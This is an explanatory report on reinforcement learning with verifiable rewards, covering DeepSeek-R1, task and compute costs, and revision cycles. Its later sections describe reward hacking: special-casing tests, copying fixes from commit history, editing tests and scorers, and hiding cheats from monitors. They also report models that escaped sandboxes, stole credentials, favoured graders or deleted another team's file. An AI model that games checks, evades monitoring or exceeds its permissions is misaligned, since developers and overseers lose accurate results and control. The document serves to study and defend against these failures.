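Training on narrow checks also lowered some other scores. The 8B model's average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests, and models that moved further from their starting point typically had lower average scores.

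### Large gains in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for much longer and started from a base model with no post-training. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. DeepSeek's reasoning data included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

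The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to about 90%. The model also wrote much longer answers and checked earlier steps more often, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a little over eight days. R1 took roughly another 80 hours on the same machines. Including 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000 by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This doesn't include pretraining, salaries, the cost of the tasks, or preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The computing still cost less than the $500,000 contract Lambert gives as an example of a small labelling contract,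 and it took less time than that contract's six weeks of deliveries.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how well a model handles open-ended requests.

| Model | Main training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with checks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
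| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with checks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training with checks alone raised the AIME score by 15 points between Dev1 and Dev2 but had little effect on performance on open-ended requests. The last stage raised the AIME score by less than two points and the score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests, by more than 25.

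DeepSeek's own language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the helpfulness preferences for that stage. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. Guo and colleagues don't specify in their account of the reward models whether people or a model assigned those labels.

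The gains on open-ended requests may overstate how much people would prefer R1. DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs of answers used in helpfulness training, using the prompt format from Arena-Hard, and another language model judges answers on that benchmark. Training could therefore have made R1 better at satisfying this kind of judge as well as more helpful.

DeepSeek limited this part of the training to 400 steps because of reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against pass-or-fail checks for 10,400 steps, and its mathematics scores were still improving late in the run.

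### New abilities or better use of old ones

R1-Zero might have learned to solve problems its base model could not, or to reliably give the correct answers its base model gave only occasionally. If RLVR mainly does the second, the gains from repeated runs on one base model will eventually run out.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's $k$ attempts is correct. It measures reliability when $k$ is 1, and which problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

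A made-up test of two problems shows how the two can diverge. Suppose training raises the pass rate on problem A from 10% to 90% but lowers it on problem B from 1% to zero:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers,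 which suggests that it could have produced similar ones.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. On the hardest AIME problems, it had done so for five of the six clear cases, a very small sample. The pattern in programming is stronger evidence, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

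Another result seemed even harder to reconcile with the idea that RLVR teaches new skills. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Training with random rewards often did little or nothing for models from other families.

Random rewards can't show a model which answers are right, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned. Researchers disagree about how:

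- One explanation is the prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the random-reward experiments left out Qwen's standard instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to such changes. A low starting score would leave a lot of room for improvement that has nothing to do with mathematics.
- Another is clipping. Random advantages should cancel out on average, but clipping can make the updates lopsided. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes these updates as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are, which is no substitute for real rewards.
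- A third is that the model had seen the test problems. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that scores on such benchmarks partly measure memory and shouldn't count as evidence of reasoning.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments that trained the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that the prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. How much this helps depends on the starting model.

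These results are a good reason to distrust claims about RLVR that rest on Qwen models alone, but they don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% did.

#### Evidence for new abilities

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. One of their programming models had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero, and they left open whether longer training would change the result. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained for longer, limited the KL divergence and periodically reset the reference model. ProRL reported finding solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model had done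 worst.

Another reply is to change what the training rewards. GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already probable, so another project that Tu and colleagues cite gave extra reward to correct but unlikely answers. Its model could then prove more theorems when given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which the developer controls the order of the tasks, can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

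Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs at a time, still argues that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". DeepSeek also attributes much of its result to the base model. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek says this data helped the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

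Tu and colleagues think RLVR works but that many reported gains are too large. Several gains shrank or disappeared when they gave the models being compared the same number of attempts and used the same prompts and test versions. They also note that trained models decline fewer questions. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, but R1's accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was only modest. A reward of 0 or 1 encourages guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer.

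Short runs on small models seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs on well-chosen tasks can probably add some new ones. Yue and colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the limits of the much larger training runs of 2026.

### How much another run can add

Even if RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, models still have a lot to gain from it. Yue and colleagues found that, with each of the six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's score with one attempt was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's score with 256. A developer could close some of this gap with each revision, and users would notice, because they rarely have 256 attempts and a way to pick out the correct one.

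But one run can make the next less productive. During Yue and colleagues' training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. If a model can no longer solve a problem, all its rollouts on that problem fail and provide no training signal for GRPO. Repeatedly training the latest checkpoint could therefore shrink the set of tasks it can still learn from. DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the original base model on correct solutions generated by the model from R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

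A developer can also give a model new abilities through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that this raised the model's score regardless of how many attempts it was allowed. A frontier lab may have no stronger model to learn from, except perhaps specialists it has trained itself. It can pretrain a better base model, but that takes far longer than a round of RLVR.

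Longer runs may add new abilities, but they delay the next release. The last run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. A lab that wants frequent releases can stop such a run early and release a smaller improvement, or release intermediate checkpoints while the run continues.

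## Time and money after the switch

A developer using RLHF has to keep buying new preference labels, but one using RLVR can buy a task once and reuse it until it is too easy for the model. Each training run still needs compute, and labs now spend far more on compute than on tasks.

### The price of tasks and environments

Labs rarely publish what they pay. The best public figures come from Barber and Denain, who reported on their 18 interviews in January 2026:

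| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Several interviewees agreed on the price of a task, but only one gave the Slack figure. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, so they can match Lambert's $500,000 labelling contract.

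A copy of a website or application can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads out its cost. A $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks would add $100 per task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks would add $1,000. A coding environment often has only one task, but it is fairly cheap to set up.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop and train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. OpenAI can reuse the copies for later models and can also train on logs from earlier runs.

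Labs still need experts to write many of the tasks. Kourabi and Patel say contracts with these experts typically last at least three months, about twice as long as Lambert's six-week labelling contract. A lab can start using the first tasks before the contract ends, but the longer contracts are hardly evidence that writing tasks is quicker than labelling.

Software can produce tasks more cheaply, but most candidates are unusable. SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended up with 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in 20.

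The startup Reflection did this on a much larger scale for its open model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it collected several million tasks from public code, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly a million of the best and hardest. At $200 each, a million tasks would have cost $200 million. Reflection found that vendors' tasks were good but expensive, and that only its own generators could supply enough tasks that were both good and hard.

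Reflection also removed coding tasks that a reference model could solve reliably, along with tasks on which models had found ways to cheat, so its collection shrank over time.

### The cost of training on one task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing cost of a task as

$$500{,}000\ \text{tokens} \times \frac{15\ \text{dollars}}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}} \times 64\ \text{rollouts} = 480\ \text{dollars}$$

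They assume that a lab uses each task in five runs, counting both research experiments and production runs, which brings the computing cost per task to $2,400. They argue that a lab spending that much on computing would be foolish to save money by buying $100 tasks, since bad tasks waste the computing. In August 2025, they predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

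The three work at Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks to AI labs, so the company benefits if labs accept this argument. The inputs to the estimate vary in quality:

- The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. A typical rollout on a leading lab's tasks used about 100,000 tokens at the time, and the forecast assumed fivefold growth in a year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost is $96 per run.
- The $15 was the public price of output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues reason that a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. The price includes any profit margin, however, so the machines may cost much less to run.
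- The 64 rollouts supposedly match the training of DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek's own paper describes groups of 16 for R1-Zero, which would lower the cost to $120 per run and $600 over five runs.

According to *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), developers usually generate groups of 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, and use 64 for especially hard tasks such as writing efficient GPU code.

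But a run can return to the same task several times. Reflection's main training jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts on nearly a million tasks, or roughly 80 per task if it spread them evenly. (Reflection elsewhere gives a figure of 100 million, which includes preparatory runs and the merging of its specialist models.) So 64 rollouts per task may be a reasonable total for one run, even though it is the wrong group size for R1-Zero.

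Mechanize's price for computing, $480 per task, is harder to defend. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month from July 2026 for chips and other hardware. If Beam's reinforcement learning had cost as much as four weeks of the entire lease, it would have cost about $140 million, or $140 per task. That is less than a third of Mechanize's figure, for slightly more rollouts. A bigger model would cost more, since Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token.

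Another estimate, from the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is that a hard software engineering task costs $10 to $1,000 in computing, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. One reader objected that this was 10 to 100 times too low, because a lab would want about 100 training steps with 100 rollouts in each. Those 10,000 rollouts seem closer to the total for a small training run than for a single task, and Beam's average of 80 is near the bottom of Redwood's range.

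Mechanize is right that a broken task wastes computing regardless of its price. Buying expensive tasks is one way to deal with this, but Beam's example suggests that a lab can also filter cheap ones. Reflection used language models to look for faults in many of its tasks and ran trial rollouts on them. These checks also cost money, but far less than $2,000 for each of a million tasks.

Total budgets show the same imbalance between computing and tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion.

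### The growth of reinforcement learning compute

Lambert compared how many GPU-hours three models used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
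| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimated) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimated) |

The Beam ratio may be too high. Lambert multiplies 10,500 GPUs by four weeks, but Reflection describes 10,500 as the capacity its system reached and doesn't say it used all of those GPUs for the full four weeks. If it used 80% on average, the ratio would be about 1.4.

Inkling 2 Small has the highest ratio, but its reinforcement learning run was not especially large. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and Lambert says the run used 2,048 GPUs for nine days. That is about three times as many GPU-hours as R1, while Beam's run used about 50 times as many. The ratio is high mostly because pretraining took less than three days. The company didn't say how many GPUs it used for pretraining,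 so Lambert estimated the number.

Measuring in GPU-hours also exaggerates the shift, because a GPU does less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when training a model. Not every developer had shifted as far. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining.

The best available figures for the largest labs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing use, which Lambert reproduces. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the estimated share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%, while the share for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

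Most of the computing in a reinforcement learning run goes into generating rollouts. At full capacity, Beam's system used 8,576 GPUs (82%) to generate rollouts and 1,920 to update the model. Running LLM judges and monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour also take computing power. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that such monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of generating the text it covers.

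### Slow rollouts and asynchronous training

The check may take only seconds, but the model must finish its attempt first. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's data on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by a result from a tool.

| Kind of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
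| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

The slowest rollouts take much longer than the median. In Beam's training, the median was about 12 minutes, but 2% of rollouts took more than an hour. At that rate, a batch of 100 rollouts has an 87% chance of containing at least one that takes over an hour. In about one of every five training steps, at least one rollout took more than six hours.

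In synchronous training, the system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for all to finish, updates the model and starts again. This works well when answers are short. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with about 650 batches of 8,192 rollouts, and each batch took about 18 minutes, including the updates. If every batch had contained a six-hour rollout, training would have taken more than five months, and most of the machines would have been idle for most of that time.

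Developers avoid this with asynchronous training, which works as follows:

1. One group of GPUs generates rollouts continuously, while another group trains the model.
2. Finished rollouts wait in a queue, and the training GPUs start on the next batch as soon as enough of them are ready.
3. After each update, the training GPUs send the new weights to the generating GPUs. Beam's system did this in 12 seconds.
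4. Unfinished rollouts carry on with the new weights, so nothing has to stop or start again.

With this method, a six-hour rollout delays only its own group. Beam's system could run about 110,000 rollouts at once.

The drawback is that the training data is less on-policy. Different versions of the model may write different parts of one rollout, and the model has changed again by the time the rollout is used for training. Chen and colleagues explain that training still works with somewhat stale rollouts, but that the model learns less well from very old ones. Developers therefore limit how old a rollout can be, and the limit was 16 updates in two of their experiments.

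In Beam's run, the average token came from a version five updates behind the one in training. The median KL divergence between the generating and training versions was 0.00022 per token, about two and a half times the 0.000087 measured just after a restart, when both used the same weights. But Reflection's other measurements showed no sign of instability. The biggest source of staleness was the gap between rollouts in the same group, probably because GRPO can't calculate an advantage until it has results to compare.

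Reflection also set a deadline for each kind of task and discarded rollouts that missed it. This limits the delay, but the model may learn less from problems that take it unusually long to solve.

Asynchronous training leaves some machines idle. In experiments with open-source software, Chen and colleagues found that the training GPUs spent 30% to 74% of their time waiting. In one experiment, these GPUs could process 2.75 rollouts a second but received only 1.95, even though three times as many GPUs were generating rollouts. Long answers were the main cause, and the system discarded 60% of the rollouts it had started.

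The 74% came from a badly chosen set of tasks. On 55% of the problems, every rollout in the group passed, so the model had nothing to learn from them. In a third experiment, the team tried to run 960 rollouts at once and exceeded its account limits with the company hosting the environments. Some environments then took an hour to start.

### When checks cost less than labels

The following calculation compares the cost of labels and tasks over several revisions. It assumes that a lab can use either for the same skill, that each revision under RLHF needs a new $500,000 labelling contract, and that RLVR needs 2,000 tasks. Before each revision after the first, the lab replaces a fraction $f$ of the tasks because they have become too easy or turned out to be faulty. If a task costs $p$ dollars, the totals after $n$ revisions are

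$$\text{labels} = 500{,}000\,n, \qquad \text{tasks} = 2{,}000\,p\,\big[1 + (n-1)f\big]$$

The table shows the revision at which the two totals are equal. After that, tasks are cheaper.

| Price per task | No tasks replaced | 10% replaced each time | 20% replaced each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Cheaper from the start | Cheaper from the start | Cheaper from the start |
| $1,000 | 4th | 6th | 16th |
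| $2,000 | 8th | 36th | Never |

At $2,000 per task, replacing 20% of the tasks costs $800,000 per revision, more than the labels would have cost. How long tasks last therefore matters about as much as their price. A lab whose models improve quickly will spend more on replacements, because its tasks become too easy sooner.

The table leaves out computing, which the lab pays for again with every revision. With Mechanize's estimate and groups of 16, computing for one run on 2,000 tasks costs $240,000. If RLHF needed no computing, $1,000 tasks that never wear out would break even at about the eighth revision instead of the fourth. If computing for RLVR cost $480 per task, one run would cost $960,000 and RLVR would never become cheaper. RLHF does use some computing, so the actual difference in computing costs is smaller.

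RLVR may be worth a higher bill on mathematics and code, where labs can gain more from it than from another round of labels. Many mathematics problems with known answers are free, and Reflection started with more than a million mathematics and science questions from public collections, vendors and its own generators. RLVR saves the most money where tasks like these already exist, and the least where experts have to write each task and engineers have to build the application it runs in.

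### When the revision cycle gets shorter

RLVR removes the wait for labels but can add weeks of training. To compare RLVR with RLHF, suppose that evaluation, safety testing and the release decision take four weeks under either method, and that retraining the reward model and running RLHF together take one week. Suppose also that the labelling contract takes six weeks, as in Lambert's example, and that the long RLVR run takes four weeks, as Beam's did.

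| Process | Labels or new tasks (weeks) | Training (weeks) | Evaluation and release (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Revisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a new labelling contract | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 4.7 |
| RLHF with labels already arriving weekly | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8.7 |
| RLVR with tasks ready, four-week run | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| RLVR with tasks ready, nine-day run | 0 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
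| RLVR with three weeks of work on tasks | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 4.7 |
| RLVR with six weeks of work on tasks | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Four-week RLVR run, then RLHF with new labels | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 3.5 |

If the tasks are ready, replacing the labelling contract with a four-week run shortens the cycle from 11 weeks to eight. Spending three weeks preparing tasks cancels that gain, and spending longer makes the cycle slower than before. A lab that already received labels every week, as Anthropic did in 2022, would add two weeks to its cycle by switching to the four-week run.

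The last row describes a lab that still wants human judgements of tone and helpfulness, and waits for the RLVR run to finish so that labellers can compare the newest answers. The lab could avoid most of that delay by using an LLM judge or collecting the labels during the run.

Labs can also prepare tasks while a model is training. Reflection changed Beam's task mixture five times during the run, and introduced a harder set of software engineering tasks 83% of the way through. If all the task work overlaps with training or with the previous revision, the cycle stays at eight weeks. Labs can overlap labelling with other work too, but the labels then judge the outputs of an older model.

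These totals exclude pretraining, which a lab can skip for many revisions. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training produced most of its gains over 18 months.

A lab can shorten the training run by adding GPUs, but only up to a point. More GPUs can generate more rollouts at once, but they can't make a six-hour rollout finish much sooner. The updates also have to happen in order, and if the generating GPUs get too far ahead of the training GPUs, the queued rollouts become stale.

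The lab can also stop training earlier and accept a lower score. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Beam solved 35% of the tasks at the first attempt when the run was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. If the run progressed evenly, it reached the 79% mark after about 22 days, so Reflection could have saved about six days by stopping there. Beam's results showed no sign of levelling off with more training, so a lab in this position can use faster training to make each release better instead of releasing more often.

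## Finding and repairing checks that reward the wrong thing

More training is worthwhile only as long as the check rewards the behaviour the developer wants. Reward hacking can ruin a training run whether a program or a reward model assigns the reward.

Verifiable rewards can be gamed, although people sometimes claim otherwise because a program applies one fixed rule and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. A deterministic check gives the same output the same reward every time, even when that reward is wrong. Unit tests are a proxy for whether a program works, just as a reward model is a proxy for what people like. A labeller's careless errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a loophole in a test is rewarded every time a rollout uses it, so the loophole may be easier to learn. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking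 as they use more reinforcement learning for work such as software development.

The claim is closest to true when passing the check is nearly the same as doing the task, as with a sum that has one right answer. A check that rejects some correct answers wastes rollouts, but it gives the model much less to exploit than one that accepts wrong answers.

### Why training finds the gap

Training reinforces whatever earns reward most reliably. Suppose a programming task is hard, so a genuine attempt passes 10% of the time, while a program that special-cases the tests always passes. At first the model special-cases the tests in only 1% of its rollouts. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model uses the two methods in the proportions found among its passing rollouts. If $h$ is the share of rollouts that cheat, then

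$$\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{1-h_{\text{new}}} = \frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{\text{pass rate when cheating}}{\text{pass rate of genuine attempts}}$$

The odds of cheating grow tenfold each round:

| Rounds of training | Rollouts that cheat | Pass rate the developer sees | Rollouts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% | 0.9% |

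In a real run, genuine attempts improve too, which slows the spread of cheating. If they passed half the time, the odds that a rollout cheats would only double each round, and cheating would need about seven rounds to reach half of all rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, the odds would grow fiftyfold each round. Hard tasks are therefore the most exposed, and developers seek out hard tasks.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives general conditions under which training against a fixed, imperfect check raises the reward while lowering correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this effect on a task where models explain the decisions of policy rules written as code, and where an exact reward is available. The researchers built seven faulty versions of the check, each with an error at one stage. In every replication, models trained with one over-lenient version earned less true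 reward than models trained with the exact check. A second lenient version reduced true reward more. The experiments used four-billion-parameter models and a single training recipe.

Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Reward hacking isn't inevitable, because a model can't learn a cheat it never tries. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole and found it harder than they expected to train models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't carry the habit from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in supervised fine-tuning experiments.

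### Common failures and their repairs

#### Special-cased tests

The usual symptom is code that, like the fake Fibonacci function, contains the expected outputs or includes conditions that apply only to the tested values.

*EvilGenie* (2025) compares ways to detect cheating on a set of programming problems modified to make cheating possible. The methods were hidden tests, LLM judges, a detector for edited test files and human review. In its results, the best method depended on whether the aim was to correct a score or to find every case for study.

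Developers can repair a check that rewards the wrong thing by generating new inputs for each rollout and hiding the scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. The two sets also differ in other ways, so access to the scoring function may not explain the entire difference.

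#### Solutions copied from later commits

When a task comes from a real bug report, the original fix may still be in the repository's history as a later commit (a saved change), or on the public web. A model that copies the fix produces a nearly identical patch after very little debugging.

Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. It found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

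The model therefore solved about 55% of all tasks by copying, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without copying. These were evaluation runs, but the same access during training would have rewarded searching as much as debugging.

Blocking specific actions may not be enough. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions and its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Blocking all network access except to a short list of sites is safer than listing what to forbid.

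#### Edited tests and tampered scoring

A sudden jump in reward, or a difficult task finished in seconds, can mean that the agent has changed the tests or the program that runs them. METR describes a script o3 wrote that reported perfect accuracy without solving any of the problems.

Developers can detect edited files by comparing them with the originals. A more reliable repair is to keep the tests and the scoring program where the agent can't reach them, take only the agent's patch, and test it in a clean copy of the repository. Developers can also plant loopholes to measure how readily a model cheats, though this catches only the cheats they thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on earlier work in which, for example, the environment contained a hidden solution file and automatically flagged any agent that read it.

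#### Answers that satisfy only the format

Suppose a developer gives 0.2 points for the right format and 0.8 for the right answer. A model that always gets the format right but solves only 5% of the problems earns an average of 0.2 points for format and 0.04 for correct answers. The format score soon reaches its maximum while accuracy hardly moves. The developer can detect this by recording the two scores separately, and can fix it by giving the format points only when the answer is correct, which Verma calls a correctness gate.

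The problem is subtler in instruction following, where Tu and colleagues cite evidence that models overfit to the few constraints used in training. Researchers found this by testing models on 58 unfamiliar constraints. They also found that RLVR can improve performance on new constraints, so training on a broader set may be part of the solution.

A check can also reward the wrong thing when an LLM judge handles part of it. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the model learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, and the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

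### Penalising cheats can hide them

A developer can also have a monitor, often another language model, read each rollout and penalise those that cheat. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero likewise writes that if a monitor's verdicts on a model's reasoning affect the reward, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

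Reading the reasoning without using it for reward avoids that incentive and can also expose cheating. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale.

Hu and colleagues train on flagged rollouts without penalising them. They confine what the model learns from those rollouts to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also removed cheats the monitors couldn't detect, and the model still learned the task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors, so for now repairing the check itself looks safer.

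### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in its production reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to cheat also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, which is a serious problem for a lab that tests its models mainly by chatting with them.

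A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the check is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but as a way of following instructions, which seems to stop the habit from spreading. Rogero notes that nobody has a good understanding of why this works, that researchers have since found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one of several defences.

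In a larger follow-up experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it was meant to stay in), stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

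That comparison alone can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of much more reinforcement learning. The environments were also chosen for their flaws, so the result shows what heavy reward hacking can do but is little evidence about the average run. The model appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of research sabotage, whereas the 2025 study did. They say the problem was very hard to spot with ordinary behavioural tests, so a lab can't count on finding it just before release.

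Work on o3 suggests the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave the model contrasting beliefs about what its users and its grader wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

### How often current models exploit checks

Published cheating rates for 2026 models range from under 1% to over 60%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and reports a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On the same test, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test also counts behavior other than tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space deleted a file that another team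 was using.

Models cheat more often when tasks are harder and shortcuts are easier. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, so the measured rate also depends heavily on the audit method.

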